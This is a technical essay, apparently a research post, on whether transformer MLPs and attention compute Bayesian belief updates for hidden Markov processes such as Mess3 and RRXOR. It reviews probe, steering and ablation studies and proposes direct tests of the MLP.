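| B, B, B, A | (0.464, 0.472, 0.064) | (0.425, 0.434, 0.142) | (0.441, 0.412, 0.147) |
| a long run of As | (0.926, 0.037, 0.037) | (0.852, 0.074, 0.074) | (0.818, 0.091, 0.091) |

The softmax removes nearly all of the error for two tokens and about two thirds of it in a long run. So at these settings, the MLP of a one-layer network has to learn a map close to a softmax of its input. Computing a softmax also involves a division, but the MLP only has to fit the resulting curve, which is smooth. This conclusion comes from a calculation. Piotrowski and colleagues did not compare their trained MLPs with a softmax, though the comparison would be simple.

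A softmax never changes the order of its inputs, so it can't correct the constrained belief when that belief ranks the states wrongly. After B, B, B, A, the constrained belief puts state 2 slightly ahead of state 1, and so does the softmax, while the exact belief favours state 1. The error is much larger at α = 0.85 and x = 0.05. After C, C, C, B, B, the softmax still leaves states 2 and 3 almost tied, while the exact belief gives state 2 a probability of 0.88. The softmax does still output valid probabilities at those settings, which the constrained belief no longer does.

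### A proof that relies on log-odds

For a quantity with two possible values, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and the score is the log-odds, logit(m) = log(m/(1 − m)). The product-and-normalize rule for two independent beliefs then becomes an addition:

σ(logit m₀ + logit m₁) = m₀m₁ / (m₀m₁ + (1 − m₀)(1 − m₁)).

In the earlier example, the beliefs 0.8 and 0.6 have log-odds of 1.39 and 0.41, which add up to 1.79, the log-odds of 0.857. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* builds a transformer that combines evidence this way. It traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who used it to break codes in the Second World War.

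In the construction, each node of a probabilistic model becomes one token with eight entries, including the node's current belief, its index and a neighbour's index. Two attention heads look up two neighbours by index and copy their beliefs into the residual stream, where the feed-forward network combines them. Repeating the layer carries out belief propagation, a standard algorithm that passes beliefs between neighbours and is exact on graphs without loops. The paper proves this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

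The proof establishes less about ordinary MLPs than the title suggests. The construction stores beliefs as probabilities, but the formula uses their log-odds, and the paper does not explain how the feed-forward network computes the log-odds. In the paper's formula for the network, only a linear map comes before the first sigmoid, and a linear map cannot compute a logarithm. The general theorem covers sigmoid transformers with any weights, but its proof, which the paper calls "definitional", relies on a graph defined from those weights so that the two computations agree.

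Hidden Markov processes would also need many layers. Their graph is a chain, so it has no loops, but an exact result takes as many passes as the chain is long, or roughly ten for ten tokens. The transition between consecutive tokens must also mix probabilities, which the log-odds formula does not do.

The paper's main measurement comes from a different kind of network, a two-layer transformer with ReLU units and about 5,000 parameters. The author trained it on random models with two variables, using the correct probabilities as targets, which is a much more direct training signal than next-token prediction. On 2,000 held-out models, its answers were off by 0.00075 on average. The author accepts that the ReLU network may reach these answers without computing log-odds. A second set of experiments, on graphs with loops, ran the belief-propagation algorithm itself instead of a transformer.

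### A network that counts with layer normalization

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* describes trained networks that do seem to work in log-odds. The researchers trained 45 two-layer transformers with GELU MLPs, one attention head per layer and a width of 16. Each group of three tokens in the data stood for a hidden cause (the parent) and two effects (the children), in random order. Each variable had two values, and a child matched its parent with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. When both children came first, the network had to infer the parent from them.

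The parent does not change within a group, so adding the log-odds from each child is exact here. With a matching probability of 0.8, one child gives the parent log-odds of 1.39, and two children that agree give 2.77, or a probability of 0.94. But attention in these networks roughly averages the two tokens, so two children that agree still give about 1.39. This is why the belief direction after attention keeps the sign of the evidence but not the number of children that support it.

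A later step has to double the value, and the researchers traced most of this amplification to the final layer normalization. The vector after attention also represents which of the three variables have already appeared. Relative to their mean, the vectors for the three variables add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus one half of the third. If the three are equally long, this part of the activations is half as long after two tokens as after one. The final normalization then divides by a smaller standard deviation, so everything else in the vector grows, including the belief. If the shrinking part made up the whole standard deviation, the belief would exactly double, as Bayes' rule requires. In the trained networks, the shrinking part makes up only some of the standard deviation, and other components supply part of the increase.

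The researchers call this effect the accumulation gain, and two further results support it. For combinations they had left out of training, the vector shrank only 67 percent as much as usual, and the log-odds for two children fell short of the correct value. When they added a fixed amount to the belief direction just after attention, the parent's log-odds moved further if two children had appeared than if only one had, and the ratio of the two shifts closely matched the gain measured from the normalization.

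In a breakdown of the change in the parent's log-odds by network component, the functional attention layer contributed most and the token embeddings came second, so the MLPs were not the main source. An experimenter who compared only the attention output with the prediction might have credited the MLPs with a step that the normalization performs. The same mistake is possible with Mess3, where experimenters often compare early activations with late ones. The mechanism would not transfer easily to Mess3, because it only has to count two equally weighted pieces of evidence, while a Mess3 network handles ten tokens whose influence fades at different rates.

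### What the output softmax requires

A network trained to predict the next token, such as a Mess3 network, ends with the unembedding and a softmax. Its predictions are right only if the token scores equal the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, up to a constant shared by all tokens. Because the unembedding is linear, those logarithms must be linear in the final activations, after any last normalization. Linear probes test whether the belief is also linear in these activations, and in Mess3 the belief is linear in the probabilities themselves.

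At α = 0.6 and x = 0.15 the conflict is slight. Next-token probabilities stay between 0.28 and 0.44, and over that range a straight line fits the logarithm to within 0.013, or about 1.3 percent of the probability. One copy of the belief triangle would therefore nearly serve both purposes. Such a small mismatch also probably does not explain the third principal component, with 21 percent of the variance, that Piotrowski and colleagues found after the MLP. At α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, the best straight line misses the logarithm by up to 0.21, about a fifth of the probability, so a network needs a further nonlinear step between the belief and the scores.

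Activations with 64 entries can hold both quantities in different directions. Balcells and colleagues found this in open language models, where linear probes could decode beliefs, next-token probabilities and their logarithms. The logarithms are not a linear function of the belief, so a linear probe that decodes the belief does not guarantee one that decodes the logarithms. When the researchers changed the belief in a layer beyond roughly the first third of the network, the logarithms decoded from later layers usually changed to match. Later layers tended to undo changes made earlier in the network. The Gemma models did not show the same pattern.

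Balcells and colleagues suggest that the models compute the logarithms of the next-token probabilities from the belief. For some processes the reverse order is impossible, because different beliefs lead to the same next-token probabilities. For Mess3, however, the logarithms determine the belief, so either order is possible and experiments are needed to find out which one the models use.

The output softmax could also spare a Mess3 network the division altogether. Suppose the last MLP has the undivided numerators N₁, N₂ and N₃, with sum S. At α = 0.6 and x = 0.15 it could compute the score of the token that matches state j as

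log(0.26S + 0.22Nⱼ).

Multiplying all the numerators by the same factor adds the same constant to every score, and the softmax cancels that constant. After A, A, the three numbers inside the logarithms are 0.165, 0.113 and 0.113. The softmax returns the correct predictions, 0.422, 0.289 and 0.289, although no part of the network has divided by the normalizer, 0.392.

Trained networks evidently do more than this, since Shai and colleagues could read a normalized belief from the activations even before the last normalization. One possible reason is that keeping the belief normalized makes the last nonlinear step, the logarithm, easier to fit. It then has to be accurate only between 0.28 and 0.44, rather than over the whole range of the undivided numbers, which vary at least 23-fold after ten tokens.

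## What linear probes show about where the belief appears

The four-layer Mess3 network ends with a normalized belief in its residual stream. To find where that belief first appears, one can fit a separate linear probe after each layer and compare the errors.

### Fits after each layer

Shai and colleagues fitted linear probes to all four layers. A probe could read the belief well from individual layers, and the belief remained readable up to the last one. (For RRXOR, only a probe on all the layers together gave a good fit.) They show the layers' errors in a bar chart and give numbers only for the end of the network, where the mean squared error was about 0.0004.

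The controls with held-out inputs and shuffled beliefs rule out overfitting, but they don't show what kind of computation produced the belief. Even a probe that used only the newest token would easily beat the shuffled control.

Ehrlich and colleagues measured a related case in finer detail. They coupled a variant of Mess3 to a two-state process, so that each process's output became the other's input, and trained four-layer ReLU networks on eight-step sequences. At many points in training, they fitted probes to the embeddings and to the residual stream after each layer and after the final normalization. The first two layers acquired nearly all of the structure. The belief about the process that acts second in each round was complete after layer two, while the belief about the other process became sharper up to the last layer.

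Neither set of fits separates attention from the MLP, because each layer contains both and the probe is fitted only to their combined result. A probe between the two would be simple to add, because TransformerLens, the library Shai and colleagues used, also records the residual stream at that point, and their trained networks are available with their code.

### How much a sum of token effects explains

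The error of a linear probe on the vector after attention should be compared with a baseline, the lowest error that any sum of separate token effects can reach. In one-layer Mess3 networks, the attention weights hardly depend on which tokens are in the sequence, so the vector is nearly such a sum. If it were exactly such a sum, the probe's error could not be lower than the baseline, because a linear probe can only rescale the terms and add them.

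For the nine contexts of two tokens, weighted equally, at α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the best sum for state 1 starts at one third. It adds 0.254 if the newest token is an A and subtracts 0.127 otherwise, then adds 0.122 if the older token is an A and subtracts 0.061 otherwise. This gives 0.709 after A, A and 0.329 after A, B, compared with exact beliefs of 0.735 and 0.316. Over all contexts and states, the mean squared error is 0.00033, and the fit explains 99.2 percent of the variance in the beliefs.

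At α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, the settings of the four-layer network, the same calculation gives an error of 0.00035, slightly less than the 0.0004 that Shai and colleagues measured. A network that could only add would have matched their result if their contexts had been only two tokens long.

Longer contexts are a harder test, but how much harder depends on the process:

| tokens in the context | error of the best sum, α = 0.6, x = 0.15 | error of the best sum, α = 0.85, x = 0.05 |
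|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00033 (0.8% of the variance) | 0.00035 (0.3%) |
| 3 | 0.00050 (1.2%) | 0.0065 (5.9%) |
| 4 | 0.00055 (1.3%) | 0.0064 (5.9%) |

The third token matters so much in the right-hand column because there the effect of one old token depends heavily on another. When the newest token is a B and the two before it were both As, state 1 has probability 0.540. If only the more recent of those two was an A, the probability is 0.119, and if only the older one was, it is 0.052. Two As together raise the probability by far more than the sum of their separate effects, since a single A followed by a B looks like noise and two As look like a change of state. The best sum can't represent this. It gives state 1 a probability of 0.181 instead of 0.052 after A, B, B, and 1.054 after A, A, A.

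The measured error of 0.0004 shows that, by its last layer, the network has combined tokens in a way that addition cannot reproduce. Most of the inputs to that network were ten tokens long, and a sum of token effects would probably have left an error of around 0.006, some 16 times larger. (Weighting the three-token contexts by their probability lowers the figure only to 0.0045.) The same probe error would be hardly any evidence of this at α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, because the best sum already reaches 0.00055 there. A high R², the share of variance explained, is even less informative, because a sum gives an R² of almost 0.99 at these milder settings. Dai and colleagues noticed this problem in a pretrained language model, where the belief triangle they recovered was still visibly noisy at high R².

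### What untrained networks contain

Even if a probe beats the best sum, the network may not have learned an update. The MLPs of an untrained network have random weights, but they are nonlinear, so they already turn the token sum into many nonlinear functions of the context. A linear probe can combine these functions to predict the belief, even though the network itself doesn't use that combination.

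In one arrangement of the coupled processes, Ehrlich and colleagues could read both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after it. Only this increase might reflect learned belief updating. Part of the R² before training comes from the newest token alone, which a probe can always read from the embedding. In four-token Mess3 contexts, the newest token explains 78 percent of the variance at the milder settings and 69 percent at the stronger ones.

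*Markovian Circuit Tracing* directly compared trained networks with untrained ones. It used two-layer networks and processes with four states and six tokens, in versions where the tokens reveal the state clearly, moderately well or hardly at all. It measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the decoded and exact beliefs, which is zero when they match perfectly.

| | trained network | untrained network | last four tokens |
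|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| medium | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| hard | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The last column comes from a linear fit to the four most recent tokens, without any network, and it did better than the trained activations in every version. The description suggests that the fit has a separate indicator for each token at each position. If so, it is an additive baseline of the kind calculated above, limited to the last four tokens.

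These networks had not learned their task very thoroughly, however. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* trained them on 1,200 sequences and stopped once the prediction loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the optimum (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). In the hard version, knowing the hidden state exactly would improve the predictions by only about 0.02 nats, so a network that ignored the context and always predicted the overall token frequencies would have met the stopping rule. The hard version therefore provides no evidence about belief updating. The networks of Ehrlich and colleagues came within 0.005 nats of the optimum. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* shows why a low probe error needs to be compared with the results from an untrained network and an additive fit, but it does not show that trained networks fail to learn beliefs.

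### The probe error over long training

In the 16 networks that Farrugia-Roberts trained for 10 million steps each, the probe error and the gap between the prediction loss and its optimum fell together. Both followed rough power laws, so each quantity shrank by about the same factor with every tenfold increase in training. Training would not steadily improve the readable belief if it were only a by-product of random nonlinear functions. In his single run of 100 million steps, however, the probe error began to rise after about 30 million.

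His explanation is that the activations settle near the exact beliefs, not on them. A one-dimensional example shows how this produces the curve. If the activation starts at 10 and settles at 0 while the exact belief is 1, the squared error starts at 81, falls to zero as the activation passes the belief, and then rises to 1. In many dimensions, the activations would pass near the exact belief without hitting it, so the error would dip without reaching zero.

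Farrugia-Roberts notes that the two falling curves show only a correlation. Better beliefs may cause better predictions, or something else may cause both. He also probed only the last layer, so the curves can't show whether the MLPs or the attention layers were improving. The late rise could also be due to the directions a probe uses.

### Readable directions and working directions

Emneby and colleagues measured how well probes could read beliefs from the original Mess3 network and steer it towards new ones. They could steer the network with one kind of probe but not with another. They fitted the probes at the final layer normalization, using every sequence of one to eight tokens, weighted by its probability. To steer the network towards a new belief, they made the smallest change to the activations that changed the probe's output to that belief, then compared the resulting predictions with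 the correct ones. They did this for 496 target beliefs from three starting points.

The two probes were ordinary least squares and ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. The reference method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which does not use the readout and instead searches for the directions along which interventions work best.

| | ordinary probe | ridge probe | DAS |
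|---|---|---|---|
| error in reading the belief | 0.000095 | 0.0040 | 0.0032 |
| error of the predictions after steering | 0.214 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
| variance of the activations along these directions | 0.000000012 | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| angle to the DAS directions | 89.8° | 28.9° | 0° |

The ordinary probe reads the belief about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but only the ridge probe works for steering. Testing on held-out sequences would not have revealed the problem. On such a split, the ordinary probe was still about ten times more accurate and still useless for steering.

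The reason is that least squares sets the weight along each principal direction of the activations to the covariance with the belief divided by the variance. A direction with variance 5 and covariance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.1, while one with variance 10⁻⁸ and covariance 10⁻⁷ gets a weight of 10. The smallest edit that moves the probe's output by 0.5 then lies almost entirely along the low-variance direction and has a size of only 0.05. An edit along the first direction would need a size of 5 to move the output as much. So small a change barely affects the network, especially in a direction it doesn't use. A ridge penalty in effect adds a constant to the variance. With a constant of 0.001, the low-variance direction's weight drops to 0.0001 and the other stays at about 0.1.

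In the Mess3 network, 91.5 percent of the ordinary probe's squared weight lay on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. That is a standard deviation of about one billionth, which is smaller than the rounding error of single-precision numbers near 1. Layer normalization probably produces this direction, because it sets the mean of the vector's entries to zero. One combination of the entries should therefore be constant, and whatever variation remains is rounding error. Since the data contained every sequence exactly once, even rounding errors can correlate slightly with the belief, and least squares magnifies the correlation.

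Ehrlich and colleagues ran into the same difficulty and solved it by fitting a linear map from the beliefs to the activations, rather than inverting a probe. They used this map to write new beliefs into the stream. A map fitted in this direction has to account for the large variations in the activations, so it can't rely on directions in which they barely vary. Ehrlich and colleagues call this choice crucial to their successful steering, and they found that the directions for reading a belief were nearly perpendicular to those for writing it.

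The directions that steer the Mess3 network show a visibly distorted belief triangle. These directions may carry the logarithms of the next-token probabilities. That is still an inference, but it explains the distortion better than the idea that the network's belief is inaccurate.

After the final normalization, only the unembedding and the softmax remain. Adding the same constant to all three token scores doesn't change the predictions, so the predictions depend on just two of the 64 dimensions, and these two must hold the log-probabilities. If the edits apply to the normalized vector, editing the other 62 dimensions cannot change the predictions.

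If the network's predictions were perfect and a probe received only their logarithms, the best linear readout of the belief would still distort the triangle. At these settings, its squared error, summed over the three states, would be 0.0034 for two-token contexts and 0.0035 for three-token contexts. The reported errors are close to these, at 0.0032 and 0.0040, but the comparison is valid only if they are also sums. Emneby and colleagues define the steering error as a sum over the three tokens but don't say whether the reading error is a sum or an average. If it's an average, the expected value would be about 0.0012, and the logarithms would explain only a third of the distortion.

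This offers a second explanation for the late rise that Farrugia-Roberts found. Once the last layer only has to supply log-probabilities, nothing in the training objective preserves an undistorted belief in the unused dimensions, so a probe could get worse while the predictions stay the same or improve. Repeating his measurements with a ridge probe, or on an earlier layer, would help distinguish the two explanations.

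### Where the interventions act

Where the experimenters intervene in the network matters for the MLP question. Emneby and colleagues edited the activations at the final normalization, while Ehrlich and colleagues edited them just before it, after all four layers. Ehrlich and colleagues steered the predictions precisely. When they moved a belief halfway to a new value, the predictions were at least 16 times closer to the correct prediction for the halfway belief than to the correct prediction for either the original or the new one.

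*Markovian Circuit Tracing* intervened after the second of two layers. In the easy version, the author replaced the activation at one position with the average activation for a chosen state. The divergence of the model's predictions from that state's true token probabilities fell from 0.785 to 0.323, while using the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. In the hard version, the right and the wrong state had almost the same effect.

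All of these edits come after the last MLP, so they test only how the unembedding uses the belief or its logarithmic form.

Dai and colleagues found that a probe could read the belief with high R² from OLMo-2-1B, an open language model, but that interventions in earlier layers failed entirely, even when they replaced the whole residual vector. This is possibly because later attention layers read the earlier tokens again and rebuild the prediction from them. If so, a belief that a probe can read in a middle layer may have no effect on the model's prediction.

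### A direct test of the MLP

A decisive experiment would have to intervene on the MLP itself. A one-layer Mess3 network is the best place to start because all of the MLP's input comes from a single attention layer.

The crudest test is ablation, which sets the MLP's output to zero and measures how much worse the predictions get. They would almost certainly get worse, but this alone would show little, because the unembedding was trained on the sum of the attention output and the MLP output, and removing either one changes the scale of its input. A fairer test replaces the MLP with the linear map that best approximates it, so that only the nonlinear part of its contribution is lost. If the MLP does the correction, the predictions should deteriorate to about the level of the best sum of token effects.

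At α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, replacing the exact belief with the best sum raises the expected loss by only about 0.0001 nats per token. An experimenter could easily miss this when estimating the loss from random sequences, but three tokens and ten positions give only 59,049 full sequences, so one can calculate the expected loss exactly. At α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, the increase for three-token contexts is a few thousandths of a nat, which is much easier to detect. But attention may not behave additively at those settings, where the constrained belief is a poor guide. The experimenter would therefore have to fix the attention weights at their averages for each pair of positions, and check that the network still predicts well, before crediting the MLP.

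Patching the MLP's input is more specific. If the vector after attention is a sum of token effects, simple arithmetic on three contexts gives the vector for a fourth:

vector(A, A, B) = vector(A, B, B) + vector(B, A, B) − vector(B, B, B).

Exact beliefs don't follow this rule. At α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, the same arithmetic on the probabilities of state 1 gives 0.052 + 0.119 − 0.006, or 0.166 before rounding the terms, but the correct probability after A, A, B is 0.540. So one can construct the left-hand vector from the other three and feed it to the MLP in place of the real one. If the resulting prediction corresponds to 0.540, attention delivered a plain sum and the MLP supplied the rest. If the prediction clearly differs from the one the real vector gives, attention must already have combined the tokens nonlinearly. At α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the two values are closer, at 0.330 and 0.383,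 so the experiment would need more precision but should still work.

Replacing the MLP with a formula tests which function it computes. The experimenter removes the MLP, calculates the exact belief from the tokens, and writes it into the residual stream through a linear map fitted to the MLP's old outputs. If the predictions hardly change, the exact belief captures what the MLP contributed. Two alternatives, a softmax of the constrained belief and a single update with the newest token, are worth testing the same way because both come close to the exact belief at the milder settings. The most informative measure is therefore whether a formula reproduces the network's own small errors in each context, rather than the average loss.

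This method has been used on attention before. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) describes recording the outputs of a softmax attention layer, training a simpler linear attention layer to imitate them, and replacing the original layer with the linear one. When the inputs had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first barely changed the loss. The same procedure would work for an MLP, with the belief formula as the substitute.

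No published study of Mess3 seems to have done any of this to an MLP on its own. Piotrowski and colleagues compared the activations before and after the MLP but did not intervene on it. Agarwal and colleagues ablated other parts of the network. On a task without hidden state changes, they removed whole layers (attention and MLP together) and single attention heads, and removing any layer raised the error more than tenfold. For hidden Markov processes, they trained a network with all its MLPs but no attention in its top two layers. At the training length of 20 tokens, its error was only 0.0016 bits, though this was about 20 times that of the full network, and at 50 tokens it grew to 1.79 bits. The MLPs in the upper layers therefore cannot sustain the update on longer sequences without attention in those layers. The opposite experiment, which keeps the attention and removes the nonlinearity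 of the MLPs, would give more direct evidence of where the multiplication and division happen.

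## Deeper networks and processes where the additive first step fails

In a one-layer network, the MLP's corrected belief is used only for the prediction. In a deeper network, the next attention layer also receives it and can pass it to later positions, so several layers can carry out at least part of the belief update recursively.

### One update per layer

In the simplest recursive scheme, attention in the first layer copies the previous token to the current position, and the MLP performs one exact update to produce the belief given the last two tokens. In the second layer, attention copies the two-token belief from the previous position, and the MLP updates it with the current token, so the belief covers three tokens. Each further layer extends the belief by one token.

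Four layers cover five tokens this way, but the four-layer network of Shai and colleagues had a context of ten tokens. The missing tokens matter little unless the recent ones conflict. Suppose that, with their settings of α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, a long run of As precedes B, C, A, B, C. The exact belief is then (0.171, 0.240, 0.590). An observer who starts from the uniform belief and sees only the last five tokens arrives at (0.082, 0.291, 0.628) and so underestimates the probability that the next token is A by 0.06.

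The first attention layer can instead sum the effects of all the tokens, and later layers can improve on the result. In a long run of As at α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the constrained belief gives state 1 a probability of 0.926, and one ordinary update with the newest token lowers this to 0.853. If each later layer takes the previous position's value and updates it once, the second layer gives 0.830, the third 0.822 and the fourth 0.820. The exact value is 0.818. Each update removes about two thirds of the remaining error because updating brings different beliefs closer together. At x = 0.05 the guaranteed shrinkage is much weaker, since an update may leave up to 89 percent of the log-odds distance between two beliefs.

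In the ICML 2025 version of their paper, Piotrowski and colleagues extend their analysis to networks with several layers and conclude that later layers refine the representations the first layer builds. This conclusion fits the scheme above, but it would also fit a series of purely corrective steps that pass no belief between positions. Mess3 is a weak test for telling the two apart, because a single layer with two heads already predicts it well. Piotrowski and colleagues also note that attention no longer matches the constrained belief in detail when the first layer has many heads.

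### Combining several tokens at once

A network can process parts of a sequence in parallel and still compute the exact belief. The belief after a sequence is the starting belief times one matrix T(z) per token, normalized to sum to 1. Matrix products can be grouped in any way, so for four tokens a, b, c and d, a network can compute T(a)T(b) and T(c)T(d) at the same time and then multiply the two results.

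In the first layer, each position multiplies the previous token's matrix by its own. In the second, it fetches the product from two positions back, which covers the two tokens before its own pair. The third layer looks four positions back and the fourth looks eight back. The number of tokens covered doubles with every layer:

| layers | tokens covered, one update per layer | tokens covered by doubling |
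|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 |

Four layers are therefore just enough for ten tokens. But each position has to hold a whole matrix instead of a belief, because the update for a block in the middle of the sequence has to work for any belief that might precede it. In Mess3 each matrix has nine entries, and multiplying two of them takes 27 products. The ReLU construction that keeps errors below 0.001 would use 864 hidden units for this, but each MLP in the network of Shai and colleagues has 256. That network would have to compute the products less accurately or exploit some special feature of Mess3.

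Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) prove in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length is enough for a transformer to approximate a hidden Markov process. They trained some transformers to output beliefs directly and others only to predict tokens, and found that the longest sequence a transformer could learn depended on its depth and on the process. Shai and colleagues interpret the depth bound as the depth needed to unroll a recurrent computation in a network without recurrence.

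The bound gives a sufficient number of layers, but some processes need far fewer. Dai and colleagues found that one layer with one head was enough for a three-state process. When they modelled the network as a linear predictor from the last n tokens, the match stopped improving at around n = 6. Tokens further back carried little evidence, so treating them exactly would barely have helped the network.

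A third way to save depth is to memorize sequences. Dai and colleagues show that one layer of ReLU units can turn a list of the last n tokens into a separate indicator for every possible sequence of n tokens, and that the correct prediction is then a linear function of those indicators. Each unit counts how many of the n tokens match its sequence and subtracts n − 1, so it is active only if they all match. With 256 units, an MLP could store all 243 five-token sequences of Mess3, or all 256 eight-token sequences of a process with two tokens. Attention would first have to deliver each token to the MLP in a separate direction. Such a network would predict exactly for sequences up to the stored length without multiplying beliefs.

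### RRXOR and the vanishing correction

In Mess3, every token is evidence about the current state, so the first attention layer can make a useful start by adding up the evidence from each token. It can't start this way on RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they agree).

The process has five hidden states: one before the first random bit, two after it (one for each value of the bit), and two after the second random bit (one for each value of the exclusive-or that comes next). Before any token arrives, the first state has probability 1/3 and the others 1/6 each.

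Suppose an observer sees a single 1. The probability of the state "the first bit was 1" rises from 1/6 to 1/3, the probability of "the first bit was 0" falls to zero, and the other three do not change. One step later, these two changes cancel exactly, because the process has added another random bit and the exclusive-or is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was. Only the newest token therefore contributes to the constrained belief.

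The reason is that each of RRXOR's three steps emits 0 and 1 equally often, so only combinations of tokens give evidence about which step the process is on. Rapid loss of information is not the cause, because the three-step cycle repeats indefinitely and an observer who has identified the current step never loses track of it.

After two tokens, the correct probability that the next one is a 1 depends only on whether they differ:

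| context | exact probability of a 1 | best sum of token effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

For two-token contexts in Mess3, the best sum explains over 99 percent of the variance in the beliefs. In RRXOR it explains half of the variance in the beliefs and none of the variance in the predictions.

To find where the blocks begin, an observer has to look at three tokens together. Each block of two bits and their exclusive-or contains an even number of 1s. If three consecutive tokens contain an odd number, they cannot be a block, and one of the three possible alignments is permanently ruled out. If the number is even, the odds of that alignment double, because the third token was certain under that alignment and had probability one half under the other two. After 0, 1, 1, the alignment in which these tokens form a block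 has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each.

The alignments that are still possible include nearly the same number of complete blocks, so the odds between any two of them are always 1 to 1 or 2 to 1. RRXOR therefore has only 36 distinct beliefs instead of a fractal. In five of them, the observer knows the state. In 16, two alignments are still possible, and in 12, all three are still possible after two or more tokens. The other three are the beliefs before any token, after a single 0 and after a single 1.

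### Where a network could combine the bits

The missing belief corrections don't prevent attention from moving the bits themselves. If attention copies the previous bit a to the position of the current bit b, the MLP can compute their exclusive-or with one ReLU unit:

a + b − 2ReLU(a + b − 1).

The unit is active only when both bits are 1, so it computes their exact product. The MLP does receive a sum, but that sum combines raw bits and is not an approximate belief that only needs warping.

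Four layers can turn this into a full solution. The first MLP computes the exclusive-or of the two newest bits. The second attention layer copies the previous position's exclusive-or, and the second MLP compares it with the newest bit to determine whether the last three tokens contain an odd number of 1s. The third attention layer collects these results from all earlier positions, and the third MLP removes the excluded alignments and rescales the rest. The fourth layer combines the probability of each alignment with the latest exclusive-or to predict the next token. One head per layer is enough if the second MLP writes its result in one of three directions, depending on the position.

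Attention can also do the first multiplication without an MLP. If the bits are written as −1 and 1, their product is −1 when they differ. A head's query can depend on the current bit and its key on the previous one, so the score can be proportional to their product. For example, a head could attend only to the two newest positions, with the previous position's score 2 higher than the current one's if the bits differ and 2 lower if they agree. The softmax then gives the previous position a weight of 0.88 if the bits differ and 0.12 if they agree. If the value vectors mark the position, the attention output already contains the exclusive-or.

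In the one-layer Mess3 networks, attention weights hardly depended on the tokens, which ruled out this second route. For RRXOR, an experimenter would have to check whether this is also true, for example by fixing the attention weights at their averages one layer at a time and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

### Trained RRXOR networks

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer network on RRXOR with the same design they used for Mess3. A linear probe could read the beliefs well only from the activations of all the layers joined together, and its error fell as training lowered the prediction loss.

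They then compared the distances between pairs of belief representations in the network with the distances between the exact beliefs, and found an R² of 0.95. Comparing them instead with the distances between the correct next-token predictions gave an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore represents distinctions that do not affect the next token, such as whether the process is about to emit its first or second random bit. The joined vector is several times as long as a single layer's, which makes any linear fit easier, but the extra length alone would not explain why the fit is better for beliefs than for predictions.

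Shai and colleagues explain the weak fit at the last layer by saying that the network can discard such distinctions before the unembedding. This doesn't explain why the earlier layers also lack a complete belief. In the four-layer solution above, different layers produce different parts of the answer, so a probe might need to read all the layers.

The result also makes one form of recursion less likely, in which attention copies a finished belief from one position to the next. An attention layer reads the residual stream at only one depth, and its value vectors are linear functions of that stream. If no single layer contains the belief in linear form, attention cannot extract it in finished form. It could still copy a nonlinear code for a later MLP to decode, or pass on intermediate results such as the exclusive-or of two bits.

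A team at a 2025 research hackathon trained another RRXOR network, with four layers, four heads per layer and no layer normalization. They looked for the attention patterns seen in networks trained on Mess3. They also found that the formula for constrained updating predicts no transfer from earlier positions for RRXOR. Yet in the last layer, attention weights decayed with distance, and value vectors formed loose clusters for the two tokens. The decay rate matched no obvious property of RRXOR and may have differed between heads.

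Decaying attention in the last layer is compatible with earlier layers forming the products first, so that attention can then usefully add up evidence. But in RRXOR, an odd triple from long ago rules out an alignment just as firmly as a recent one, so exact inference does not explain the decay.

The network also fell short of optimal performance. The team scored it at 89 percent, which is the lowest possible loss divided by the loss it achieved. For inputs of ten tokens, the lowest possible loss averages 0.834 bits per token. A network that always gives both bits equal odds has a loss of 1 bit per token, so it scores 83 percent without learning anything. On such inputs, a score of 89 percent would mean that the network captured only about 38 percent of the available improvement. For very long inputs, the share would be about three quarters. Its attention patterns may therefore belong to a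 partial solution.

None of these measurements shows whether the MLPs or the attention weights combine the bits. A sum predicts nothing on RRXOR, so the network must multiply somewhere, but either component could do it.

### A new process for every sequence

A network trained on a single process can store that process's transition matrix and likelihood vectors in its weights. Agarwal and colleagues' nine-layer network could not do this because every sequence came from a new process, with each row of the transition and emission matrices sampled uniformly from all possible distributions. The researchers instead gave the network both matrices in a ten-token header.

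The network's predictions differed from the exact ones by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats. The reported total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is 0.018, which is too large to be consistent with that divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.00011 limits the average distance to 0.0074, or to 0.015 without the factor of one half. A distance of 0.018 would require a divergence of at least 0.00065. The predictions are close to exact under either reported figure. Relabelling the hidden states in the header did not change the error, so the network did not rely on fixed meanings for the state numbers.

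This accuracy depended on the training setup. To compare architectures, Agarwal and colleagues used another transformer of nearly the same size. Its predictive entropy was off by 0.049 bits on average, about 650 times the main network's error.

In the same comparison, networks made only of MLP layers failed, with an entropy error of about 0.4 bits at every length, even though they had 18 to 20 layers and received the entire context as input. Training did not find the solution when feed-forward layers had to do everything, including locating the relevant tokens. This is not evidence against MLPs doing the multiplication inside a transformer, where attention supplies their inputs.

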